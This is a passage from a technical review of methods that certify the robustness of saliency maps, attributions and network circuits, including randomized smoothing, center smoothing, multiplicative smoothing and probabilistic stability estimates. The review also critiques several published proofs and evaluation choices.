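Sparsifying also gives a guarantee for single features. If a pixel ranks in the top fraction τ on at least half of the noisy copies, its average is at least 0.5. The averages of all n pixels add up to τn, so at most 2τn pixels can have an average that high. With unlimited copies and a perturbation much smaller than σ, the pixel is guaranteed to stay within the top 2τn places. At σ = 0.25, ρ = 0.03 and 8,192 copies, the guarantee weakens to about the top 2.9τn places.

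Levine and colleagues tested the method on 64 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a standard network. They set K to 20% of the inputs, or about 30,000 values, and ρ to 0.03, and reported the overlap guaranteed for at least 60% of the images. The guarantees were no longer empty, but they covered only very small changes. An ℓ2 change of 0.03 is enough to alter a single pixel value by about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, if all the others stay the same. The random changes in Ghorbani and colleagues' baseline altered every value by that much, giving an ℓ2 length of about 12, or 400 times as large.

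In an attack on CIFAR-10 images, the size of a map's certificate was a poor guide to its actual stability. A slightly relaxed form of Sparsified SmoothGrad kept more of its top features than ordinary SmoothGrad did, but the squared variant, whose certificate is practically zero, did about as well as the relaxed form. A near-zero certificate may therefore mean only that the proof technique doesn't suit the map.

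### A redesigned map, certified only by rank

Levine and colleagues designed Sparsified SmoothGrad to be certifiable, and the certificate covers only its ranking of features. It gives no guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad maps. The sparsified map also measures how often a pixel's gradient ranks near the top, rather than the average gradient. Suppose one pixel is barely inside the top tenth on every noisy copy, while another has by far the largest gradient on half of the copies and almost none on the rest. With τ = 0.1, the first pixel gets a value of 1 and the second gets 0.5, although the second may have a much larger average effect on the model's score. The sparsified map is also not the gradient of any smoothed score, so the identity that links SmoothGrad to a smoothed model doesn't help interpret it.

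Levine and colleagues reply that people read saliency maps by the rank of the entries, because an entry's absolute size means little once software has rescaled the map for display. People also often clip the highest values so that more than a few pixels are visible. Liu and colleagues, whose certificate is described below, add that tasks such as locating an object in an image mostly depend on the top-ranked pixels.

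This is a good reason to certify a ranking instead of exact values, but it doesn't show that users want the sparsified map's ranking. To support that, Levine and colleagues show side-by-side pictures in which the sparsified and ordinary maps look similar. Two maps can also share most of their top features and still differ in an important way. If K is 30,000, a guaranteed overlap of 90% still lets 3,000 values drop out, enough to cover a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels in all three colour channels.

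### Points instead of votes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, kept the top-K overlap as their measure but replaced the yes-or-no vote with points. On each noisy copy, every pixel receives points according to its rank, gradually decreasing from first place to last. The final map shows each pixel's average points across the copies.

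Their proof uses the Rényi divergence, as Li and colleagues had done for predictions. In the basic case of Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 perturbation of length L, it works as follows:

1. The noisy copies of the original input and those of the perturbed input form two distributions whose divergence is αL²/(2σ²), where α > 1 selects one member of the Rényi family.
2. Processing the copies cannot increase this divergence. The points on each copy add up to 1, so the average map is itself a probability distribution: the chance of picking each pixel if one draws a noisy copy and then a pixel in proportion to its points. The two maps therefore differ by at most the same divergence.
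3. A formula gives the smallest divergence that could push more than a chosen fraction of the features out of the top K. If step 1 allows less than this, the overlap is guaranteed.

In the five-feature example, this method guarantees that two of the top three features stay in the top three when the input moves a distance of up to about 0.14, slightly less than the 0.17 from Levine and colleagues' condition.

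Liu and colleagues' main claim, however, concerns attacks that may change every pixel by a small amount. They use generalized normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 for these attacks, which has a flatter peak and thinner tails than Gaussian noise. They report guaranteed overlaps of 67%, 51% and 27% when each pixel value can change by up to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The overlaps they measured under attack were 67%, 66% and 63%. However, they designed the attack against plain gradients, and one aimed at their own method might lower the overlap further.

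The guarantees for these per-pixel attacks appear to be wrong. The proof calculates the divergence for noise on a single value, but with independent noise the divergences of all the values add up. One counterexample, new here and not a published result, is a saliency method that ranks the left half of the image first if the average brightness is below some threshold, and the right half first if it is above. Averaged over 150,000 values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts the brightness by only about 0.0003. If the original image's average brightness is 0.015 below the threshold, the method ranks the left half first for practically every noisy copy. Brightening every pixel by 0.03 moves practically every copy above the threshold, and the overlap drops to zero. The theorem is supposed to hold for any saliency method, so it cannot guarantee 51% at that distance. The argument for ℓ2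 perturbations with Gaussian noise doesn't have this flaw.

*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes the missing penalty. It applies the Rényi approach to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute attention weights for them. People often read these weights as an explanation. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained for denoising, before passing the image to the transformer. To cover per-pixel attacks, the variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of input values. To check the certified radius, the researchers attacked the smoothed model and succeeded 23% of the time at 1.5 times the radius and 64% at twice the radius. Those attacks targeted the prediction, so they don't show how tight the guarantee is for the attention map.

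Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the work and could not verify either of the two theorems they examined as stated. They found a counterexample to one and repaired the other, partly by using the earlier result of Liu and colleagues. They did reproduce the experimental trends. For one model under attack, for instance, the method raised the share of pixels on which the explanation matched the object's outline from 73% to 77%, though in some cases it took more than ten times as long to run. Kurek and colleagues also object to the word "faithfulness", because the definition only requires the top-ranked features and the prediction to be stable. An explanation that always highlighted the centre of the image would meet the first requirement.

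Certificates based on voting don't need Gaussian noise. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) covers networks that classify graphs, such as molecules or social networks, and explains a prediction by listing the most important edges. The method divides the graph into parts and takes a vote across them on both the class and the important edges. The explanation is safe against M changed edges if the relevant lead in votes exceeds 2M. Because the method uses no random sampling, the guarantee is certain rather than very probable.

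### Distances other than rank

Overlap is one way to compare two outputs. In *Center Smoothing* (2021), Kumar and Goldstein bound the change in an output under almost any measure of distance, as long as going from one output to another through a third is never much shorter than going directly. The function being smoothed doesn't have to be bounded. They add Gaussian noise to the input, compute the output for each noisy copy and look for the smallest ball that contains at least half of these outputs. The centre of that ball is the smoothed output.

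To certify it, they find a ball of radius R around this centre that still contains more than half of the outputs after any permitted change to the input. The smallest ball containing at least half of the changed input's outputs has a radius of at most R and shares at least one output with the first ball, so the two centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very hard, so in practice they use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others as the centre, which raises the limit to 3R.

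For a face detector, the certificate guarantees that the boxes drawn around a face before and after a perturbation of length up to 0.5 overlap by at least 80% (the area the boxes share divided by the area covered by either). This is the median result for 50 images, with σ set to half the length of the perturbation.

Kumar and Goldstein did not test saliency maps, which are a harder case. Noise hardly moves the box around a face, but it can rearrange a gradient map almost completely. Because the centre is one of the noisy outputs, not an average, the differences between individual maps do not cancel out. Ghorbani and colleagues measured an overlap of less than 30% under mild random noise. On the scale used for the face boxes, where 1 means no overlap, this is a distance of more than 0.8. If R is that large, 3R exceeds the greatest possible distance, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

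Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, also consider center smoothing too loose for this purpose. They instead certify the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed maps, which is 1 when the maps are proportional, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are exact opposites. Unlike the top-K overlap, cosine similarity depends on the relative sizes of all entries.

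Their method averages maps over noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input. When the input moves by a distance ε, the ball moves with it, and the average can change only because of the regions that belong to one ball but not the other. This limits the change in the map to some length a, which depends on the volume of those regions and on how large an unsmoothed map can be. If ‖h‖ is the length of the original smoothed map, their guaranteed similarity is

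T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²).

For ε = 0.5, they report guarantees of 0.30 to 0.51 for a standard network on the MNIST handwritten digits and 0.26 to 0.30 on ImageNet, with r between 0.5 and 3.5.

These figures do not follow from the argument. The formula for T gives the similarity when the map moves by a at right angles to its original direction, but a move of the same size that is partly backwards can lower the similarity further. The true minimum is √(1 − a²/‖h‖²) when a is smaller than ‖h‖. When a is larger, the map can reverse completely, which gives a similarity of −1. Any T below about 0.71 means that a is larger than ‖h‖, and every figure reported for MNIST and ImageNet is below that threshold. At T = 0.30, a is more than three times the length of the map.

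High dimensions make it hard to do better this way. In a space of 150,000 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share practically no volume, so the two averages come from entirely different inputs. For the balls to share a third of their volume, their radius would have to be about 100, which is similar to the typical length of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each setting and never went below their bound. This suggests that the maps of those networks are fairly stable under that attack, but it isn't a proof.

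Even a valid bound on similarity or overlap does not show which parts of a map to trust. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls such image-level bounds "non-interpretable" and certifies individual pixels instead.

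## The view that certificates carry over: guarantees for each pixel or circuit component

Certifying a map pixel by pixel shows which parts would stay the same under a small change to the input. It also keeps a small group of unstable pixels from weakening the guarantee for an otherwise stable map. The method comes from image segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel.

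### Certified segmentation

In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) extended randomized smoothing from one class per image to one class per pixel. They began with two simple approaches that fail.

The first treats the whole map of labels as a single class and takes a vote over the noisy copies. Two copies then count as votes for the same map only if their labels match at every pixel. An image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, so even if each pixel independently kept its usual label on 99.9% of copies, practically no copy would reproduce the usual map.

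The other approach certifies every pixel separately and reports the smallest radius, so one unstable pixel leaves the whole image without a guarantee. Errors also accumulate across pixels, so 50,176 tests with a 0.1% risk each could produce about 50 false guarantees.

Fischer and colleagues solved this by letting individual pixels drop out. They choose a threshold τ of at least one half (unrelated to the fraction τ in Sparsified SmoothGrad). A pixel gets a label if one class wins more than a share τ of its votes, and otherwise the method abstains on that pixel. Every labelled pixel then has the same certified radius,

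R = σΦ⁻¹(τ),

which is the formula of Cohen and colleagues with pA = τ and pB = 1 − τ.

The method computes a p-value for each pixel, which is the probability of getting at least the observed number of votes if the true share were only τ. The Bonferroni correction accepts a pixel if its p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of pixels and α is the permitted risk of even one false guarantee in the image. The Holm correction can accept more pixels. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, accepting pixels until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Both corrections are valid however strongly the pixels depend on one another.

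Smoothing reduced accuracy modestly on Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes with about two million pixels each. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17. In one configuration, the smoothed model labelled 88% of pixels correctly and abstained on 6%. The same network without smoothing reached 89%, and a network trained without noise reached 96%. Certifying an image took 76 seconds, while an ordinary prediction took 0.4 seconds.

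According to the theorem, the output for a labelled pixel stays the same everywhere within R, and *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) repeats this claim. But the proof shows only that the winning class keeps more than half of the votes, not that its share stays above τ. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, a perturbation of length 0.10 can lower a share from 0.76 to about 0.52. The same class still wins, but a fresh run on the perturbed image would abstain. Only a pixel with a share above about 0.91 is sure to keep its label in a fresh run. A perturbation within R can therefore remove a pixel's label, but the lemma on smoothed functions implies that no pixel can switch to a different label until the perturbation is longer than 2R.

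### Important, unimportant or undecided

Sorting the pixels of a saliency map into two classes turns it into a segmentation. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz, Fritz and Schiele use this to certify any attribution method, meaning any procedure that scores input features. As in Sparsified SmoothGrad, they find the share of noisy copies on which each pixel ranks in the top K per cent. They call a pixel important if that share is provably above τ, unimportant if the share on which it misses the top K per cent is provably above τ, and undecided otherwise.

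In the resulting picture, important pixels are coloured, unimportant ones are white and undecided ones are grey. Maps for several values of K can also be overlaid to show a hierarchy. For a photograph of a fish, one method's certified map covers the whole fish at K = 50 and little more than its eye at K = 5.

The team tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet models, comprising three ResNets, the older convolutional network VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence, and set σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, with 100 noisy copies of each image. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.6745, the radius is 0.15 × 0.6745 = 0.101, which agrees with the reported 0.10. The noise vectors are far longer, typically about 58.

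The permitted risk of error is 0.1% for the whole map. With a Bonferroni correction over 50,176 pixels, each p-value has to be below about 0.00000002. A pixel therefore needs at least 96 of the 100 votes to pass, whereas 89 would be enough if it were the only pixel. A pixel with a true share of 0.90 would get 96 votes only about 2% of the time, so the map would usually leave it undecided, even though its share is well above 0.75. A grey pixel may be unstable, or 100 copies may have been too few to tell.

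The shortage of copies is obvious at stricter thresholds. At τ = 0.95, the team found that no method certified anything. No method could have, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 0.95 wins all 100 votes with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, which exceeds the permitted 0.1%. With the correction for 50,176 pixels, even a unanimous vote would need 346 copies.

### RISE and LRP do best

The team measured stability by the percentage of pixels certified as either important or unimportant. To measure localization, they arranged four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, used each method to explain one class, and calculated the fraction of certified important pixels that fell inside that class's photograph. Guessing gives 25%. Finally, they deleted the certified important pixels, starting with the most important, and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell. A steep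 fall suggests that the model was using those pixels.

RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did well on all three measures. RISE runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and combines the masks into a map according to the resulting scores. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer so that the total is preserved. When the methods scored input pixels directly, RISE had the highest certification rate and LRP the second highest. Deleting their certified pixels also produced the steepest falls in confidence.

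RISE probably benefits from already being an average. Each map combines 6,000 masks, which start as coarse grids of 6 by 6 cells, so small changes in the image have little effect on any one pixel's score. It also takes a lot of computation, because applying 6,000 masks to each of 100 noisy copies requires 600,000 runs of the model per image. On the vision transformer, where the team did not test LRP, RISE was the only method to keep a good balance between stability and localization.

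At the input layer, certification rates were close to zero for most gradient methods (guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and plain gradients). Yet plain gradients had the best localization score of the methods that work backwards from the output. This is possible because the localization score ignores undecided pixels, so a method can score well on the few that remain.

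The certification rate can mislead in the other direction when K is small, because it also counts pixels certified as unimportant. If a method ranked pixels at random on every noisy copy, then at K = 5 each pixel would miss the top 5% on about 95% of copies, well above the threshold of 0.75. With enough copies, the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant, and the random method would get a perfect rate. At K = 50, the procedure would certify no pixels. This calculation is new to this report, but in the published results, the certified pixels also shift from important to unimportant as K falls.

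### Stable maps without content

The team also applied every method at the final spatial layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid of features, and enlarged the resulting maps to image size. Most methods became more stable there, and most located the right photograph well. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates on the convolutional networks, but they located objects no better than chance.

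Their maps were nearly constant, grid-like patterns. The team attributes these to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.

The architecture of the ResNets suggests a simpler cause. These networks average their final feature map over all positions and pass the result through one linear layer, so the gradient of a class score at any position in that map is the weight for that class divided by the number of positions, whatever the image. A map made from this gradient is perfectly stable because it contains no information about the image.

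Certifying that a map is stable therefore does not show that it is informative. The deletion test also missed the problem, because removing the pixels in these patterns made the model's confidence fall steeply. The team suspects that blacking out a grid of pixels disrupts the image wherever the object is. Only the localization test, which has a known right answer, revealed that the maps were uninformative.

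### From pixels to parts of a network

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three verdicts to explanations of a network's internal workings. A circuit is a set of network components, such as channels or connections, that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. To find one, they usually collect examples of a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, score every component on them and keep the highest-scoring fraction. Swapping a few photographs for equally good ones can produce a very different circuit.

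The source of instability here is the choice of examples, so the method deletes examples at random instead of adding Gaussian noise:

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Run the circuit-discovery algorithm on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the algorithm selects each component.
4. Certify a component as in the circuit if its share is provably above τ, as out if the algorithm leaves it out that often, and abstain on the rest.

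The certified circuit contains only the components certified as "in". The correction for multiple tests is the same as in segmentation, with components in place of pixels.

The radius is now a number of edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Suppose someone makes r edits. With probability pʳ, a random draw deletes all the edited examples, and the algorithm sees the same subset as before. A component's share can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half if τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2, which gives

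r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. The formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to a radius of one edit. As a check, one edit can lower a share from 0.95 to 0.55, and two can lower it to 0.31.

They state that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged" within this radius, but their proof covers only the majority decision, as in segmentation. For example, an algorithm might select a certain channel unless the dataset contains one particular photograph. Without the photograph, the channel's share is 1 and it belongs to the certified circuit. Once someone adds the photograph, 40% of the subsets contain it and the share falls to 0.6, so the method abstains and the channel drops out of the circuit after a single edit. The proof does rule out a switch from "in" to "out" for up to four edits at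 these settings.

### Smaller circuits, with a doubtful gain in accuracy

For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Anani and colleagues used 50 photographs to search for a circuit. They then switched off every channel outside it and measured how often the remaining network predicted that class. The table gives their best results for ResNet-101, with the share of channels kept in brackets.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
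|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A: natural images chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred images | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside ImageNet's classes | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and score higher in every row, but the score has a serious weakness because it tests each circuit only on images assigned to its own class. A circuit that predicted "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles. The last row suggests that such a bias contributes to the high scores. ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so none of those classes can be correct, yet the certified circuits predict the target class 98% of the time. A fairer test would also measure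 how often a crocodile circuit predicts "crocodile" for images of other things.

The size of the gain also depends on how the algorithm scores channels. The table shows results for a gradient-based relevance score. With two other scoring rules, accuracy on ImageNet rose by only one or two percentage points, and on the vision transformer the certified and ordinary circuits performed almost equally well.

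Anani and colleagues argue that certification removes misleading cues. For digital watches, the channels on which the method abstained responded mainly to hands and wrists, while the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials. Leaving out the hand and wrist channels may make the circuit better at detecting watches. But if the full network uses wrists to recognize watches, the circuit describes the network less accurately without them.

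Both the averaging and the high threshold contribute to the improvement. When the researchers kept every channel selected in more than half of the same 1,000 subsets, the resulting circuits beat the ordinary ones but fell well short of the certified ones. Certification adds little computation because the scores for each image can be reused. Finding a certified circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for an ordinary one.

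The objection about accuracy applies less to the language experiments, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Anani and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on two versions of a task where it must name which of two people received an object, and on a task where it must give a year later than a given one. On ordinary prompts, certified and uncertified circuits all scored 100%, but the certified ones used 38% to 75% fewer connections. On prompts with added distractions, the largest gain in accuracy was from 85% to 91%.

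The certified radii for language range from 8 to 59 edits on datasets of only 100 prompts. The largest requires p = 0.99, which leaves one prompt per subset on average and none in 37% of draws. The guarantee then depends on how the software handles an empty subset. If it returned an empty circuit, no component could get a share above 63%, and none could be certified as part of the circuit. If it drew again until at least one prompt remained, the argument above would cover only 33 replacements instead of 59. Large radii also need more data for images. Circuits certified for 59 edits performed poorly with 50 photographs per class but, with 1,000, beat the ordinary circuits.

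### Checking a circuit against its network

A discovery algorithm that always returned the same ten channels would also pass the test for certified circuits, whatever those channels did. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) certify a circuit's behavior more directly. They prove that a fixed circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a given distance of a photograph.

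The proof uses a verifier rather than random sampling. A verifier is a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The method connects the circuit and the full network to a shared input and uses the verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. To find a small circuit, it starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement.

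They compared these verified circuits with ones found by checking agreement only at sampled inputs, using four small vision benchmarks. The circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance across the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the verified circuits always did, by construction. The verified circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 19 filters, compared with 16, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

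A circuit's output also depends on the values substituted for the missing components, usually zeros or averages. Hadad and colleagues can therefore require the circuit to agree with the full model for every value those components could take as the input varies over a region. Circuits found with zeros or averages met this requirement in only 33% to 63% of cases.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a given circuit matches its network near certain inputs, but another set of examples might lead to a different circuit that matches equally well. Anani and colleagues limit how much the choice of examples can affect the result, without proving that the circuit behaves like the network. Their method also works with larger models because it only has to run the discovery algorithm many times, whereas current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art networks.

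*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) checks content without a verifier by computing confidence intervals for how well a causal claim about a network holds under interventions on its components. This works for circuits in GPT-2 Small, but the result depends on which interventions one samples and how often.

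## The view that worst-case guarantees ask for too much

Some researchers want guarantees for explanations but object to worst-case certificates. Proving that no small change matters usually requires smoothing the model so heavily that it loses accuracy, and the proof then covers only very small changes. These researchers would rather measure how often a change matters, which requires little or no smoothing.

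Much of this work also defines stability differently from Gaussian certificates for saliency maps, which limit how much the explanation changes when the input changes. Here the explanation is a fixed set of features, such as the top-ranked quarter of an image's patches. The model predicts a class from those features alone, with the rest set to zero. The explanation is stable if the model still predicts that class when given more of the image.

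*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example of an unstable explanation. A vision transformer classifies a photograph as a goldfish with 99% confidence, and with 96% confidence when given only the top-ranked quarter of the patches. When one more patch is added, the prediction changes to "axolotl", with 55% confidence. If the selected patches accounted for the prediction, revealing a little more of the photograph should not change it. An explanation that includes the whole image is trivially stable, so stability is only useful for short explanations.

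### Random masking in place of Gaussian noise

If an image has n features and the explanation contains k of them, there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ possible sets of features to add, usually too many to check. Xue and colleagues therefore certify only additions of up to r features. They also certify the reverse case, which starts from the whole image and hides up to r features outside the explanation.

Gaussian noise doesn't suit this problem because it alters features without hiding them. In a mask, 1 shows a feature and 0 hides it, so noise that turns a 0 into 0.1 gives the model a faint copy of a feature that should be hidden. Multiplicative smoothing (MuS) instead keeps each feature with probability λ, sets it to zero otherwise, and averages the model's class probabilities over many random masks. A smaller λ means heavier smoothing.

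The certificate follows from a short argument:

1. Adding one feature to the explanation affects a masked copy only if the random mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability λ.
2. Adding r features therefore affects at most a share λr of the masked copies.
3. On each affected copy, a class probability can change by at most 1, so its average changes by at most λr.
4. The top class stays ahead as long as its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2λr.

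In mathematical terms, the smoothed model is λ-Lipschitz, meaning that each added feature changes its output by at most λ. If pA and pB are the average probabilities of the top two classes when only the explanation is visible, the certified radius is

r = (pA − pB)/(2λ).

With λ = 1/8, pA = 0.85 and pB = 0.05, the radius is 3.2, so revealing up to three more features cannot change the class.

The argument still works if features aren't masked independently. Xue and colleagues therefore derive every mask from a single random number, so that only 64 different masks exist. Running the model on all 64 gives the exact average, which makes the guarantee certain, unlike the sampled certificates of randomized smoothing.

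### A low ceiling and a loss of accuracy

The lead pA − pB cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). This allows at most one added feature at λ = 1/2, two at λ = 1/4 and four at λ = 1/8. Independent masks would support a slightly tighter bound. A calculation new to this report shows that the maximum would rise from four to five at λ = 1/8 but stay at two at λ = 1/4. No proof that relies on the averaged probabilities alone could do better with independent masks, because the base model might switch class whenever its input includes any added feature.

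To certify even one added feature, the model has to work with at least half of its input missing. In practice it receives much less than half. Xue and colleagues divide each image into 64 patches and typically use the top 16 as the explanation. At λ = 1/8, the random mask hides most of those 16, leaving two visible on average.

On DebugML, a blog where they describe the method, Xue and colleagues report testing a vision transformer in this setting on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The explanations came from SHAP, which credits each feature with its average contribution across many combinations of features. For about 20% of the photographs, the explanation led to the original class and had a certified radius of at least 1% of the image, or about one patch. The certificates seem very conservative. When Xue and colleagues attacked 250 explanations, they often found no harmful addition within a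 radius of up to half the image, although a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists.

Accuracy fell as λ decreased, even though every model had been fine-tuned on masked inputs. ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than the vision transformer and the language model RoBERTa. In 2023, Xue and colleagues called the loss "only a small cost to accuracy", but in 2025 Xue and Wong, with Jin and others, described the "severe performance trade-offs" of such smoothing.

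### Hard and soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard from soft stability in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. An explanation has hard stability at radius r if adding up to r features never changes the predicted class. Soft stability is measured by the stability rate, which is the share of all such additions that leave the class unchanged. A stability rate of 1 is equivalent to hard stability.

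The stability rate can distinguish explanations that look alike. In one example on DebugML, LIME and SHAP select largely the same patches of an image, but at radius 2 the stability rate is 0.37 for LIME's explanation and 0.76 for SHAP's. Neither has hard stability at that radius, so a yes-or-no certificate would give the same result for both.

Jin and colleagues estimate the rate with their Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA):

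1. Draw N additions at random, with equal probability, from all those of up to r features.
2. Run the model on the explanation together with each addition.
3. Report the fraction of these runs in which the class stays the same.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ log(2/δ)/(2ε²),

where log is the natural logarithm. Jin and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.1, which gives 2.996/0.02 = 149.8, or 150 runs of the model. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 runs, and an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence requires about 26,500. The number doesn't depend on the model, the radius or the number of features. An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* includes an example in which 96.7% of 150 additions of up to four patches preserved the class. With 90% confidence, the true rate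 is therefore at least 86.7%.

SCA works on the original model, whereas a MuS certificate covers only the smoothed one. It also has no ceiling on the radius.

Jin and colleagues say SCA can also certify hard stability. If all N sampled additions preserve the class and N ≥ log(δ)/log(1 − ε), then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of the possible additions can change it. With ε and δ at 0.1, this takes 22 runs. But up to 10% of additions could still change the class, so the result shows strong soft stability and does not prove hard stability.

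### The comparison with masking certificates

Jin and colleagues tested a vision transformer, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches. They also tested RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets from the TweetEval benchmark. The explanations were the top 25% of features according to LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or MFABA (another gradient-based method), with a random selection as a baseline.

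For the image models, SCA generally gave much stronger guarantees than MuS, whose certificates cover at most one, two or four patches, depending on λ. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method beat random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods were harder to distinguish, and MuS was sometimes competitive at small radii, but only with λ = 1/8.

Jin and colleagues compare different guarantees for SCA and MuS. For SCA, they plot the estimated stability rate. For MuS, they plot the fraction of images with a certified radius of at least r, so an image without a certificate counts as zero even if nearly every addition would preserve its class. The gap between the curves therefore shows how much more one can claim after giving up the worst-case guarantee, not that SCA is better at proving the same guarantee.

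The stability rate also gives small additions little weight, because it counts every possible set of added patches equally. The explanation takes up 49 of the 196 patches, leaving 147 to add. There are about 19.2 million ways to add up to four of them, and 97% of these add exactly four. Fewer than one in 100,000 add a single patch. If every single-patch addition changed the class and no larger one did, the stability rate at radius 4 would still be above 0.9999. At radius 100, a random draw typically adds about 74 patches, because there are more sets of that size. Jin and colleagues mention that one could avoid this problem by estimating a separate rate for each number of added features and reporting the lowest.

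### Mild smoothing

Jin and colleagues still see some value in smoothing. They found that mild masking, with λ of at least 0.5, often made models more stable with little loss of accuracy. Stability improved most clearly for the two ResNets, and RoBERTa gained more than the vision transformer. Accuracy fell more gradually for the transformers, probably because their original training already included random masking. The experiment used 200 images and 200 texts, with randomly selected features as the explanations, so it tests the models' tolerance of added features more than the quality of any explanation method.

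Their theorem gives a reason for the improvement. Any score that depends on which features are visible equals a sum of weights, one for each group of features, where a group's weight is included only if all its features are visible. A random mask keeps all k features of a group with probability λᵏ, so smoothing multiplies that group's weight by λᵏ.

Adding features to an explanation changes the score only through the groups that the new features complete. Let Q be an upper limit on the average size of this change, calculated from the weights, and let γ be the change needed to flip the class. At most a share Q/γ of the additions can then flip it, because a larger share would push the average change above Q. The stability rate is therefore at least 1 − Q/γ. Smoothing multiplies every weight in Q by λ or less, which raises the lower bound to

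1 − λQ/γ.

The gap between the bound and 1 shrinks to λ times its original size. If the bound was 0.6 for the original model, it becomes 0.7 at λ = 0.75 and 0.8 at λ = 0.5.

The published proof wrongly leaves out groups that combine features from the explanation with added ones. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both visible, and the explanation consists of feature 1. The published formula gives Q = 0, and so a stability rate of 1, although adding feature 2 changes the class. Including the mixed groups in Q fixes the proof and keeps the factor λ.

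A more serious limitation is that the theorem uses the same γ for the original and the smoothed model, although masking can also bring the score closer to the point where the class changes. If one class's lead over another is a sum of separate contributions from the visible features, masking multiplies the lead and every change to it by λ, so the stability rate doesn't change. The theorem also concerns a lower bound, which can rise while the actual rate stays the same. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

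### Trust regions for explanations

Sampling can also test whether an explanation still applies when the input changes. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) start with an explanation that makes its own predictions, such as the linear formula that LIME fits around one input. They look for the largest box around that input in which the formula's predictions agree with the model's to at least a chosen level. Within this trust region, one could reuse the explanation instead of computing a new one for each input.

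The Ecertify algorithm needs only the model's outputs. It samples points in a box and measures the agreement at each one. It then tries a larger box if every point passes, or a smaller one if any fails. The simplest version samples the box evenly. The most elaborate version picks random starting points, samples around each, keeps the half with the worst agreement nearby, and repeats. This concentrates the queries where a failure seems most likely, much as an attacker would.

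Like SCA, Ecertify tests the original model. But Dhurandhar and colleagues define success by the worst point in the box, which makes their goal more ambitious than soft stability. With Q evenly sampled points, the probability of finding agreement within ε of the true minimum is at least

1 − exp(−QF),

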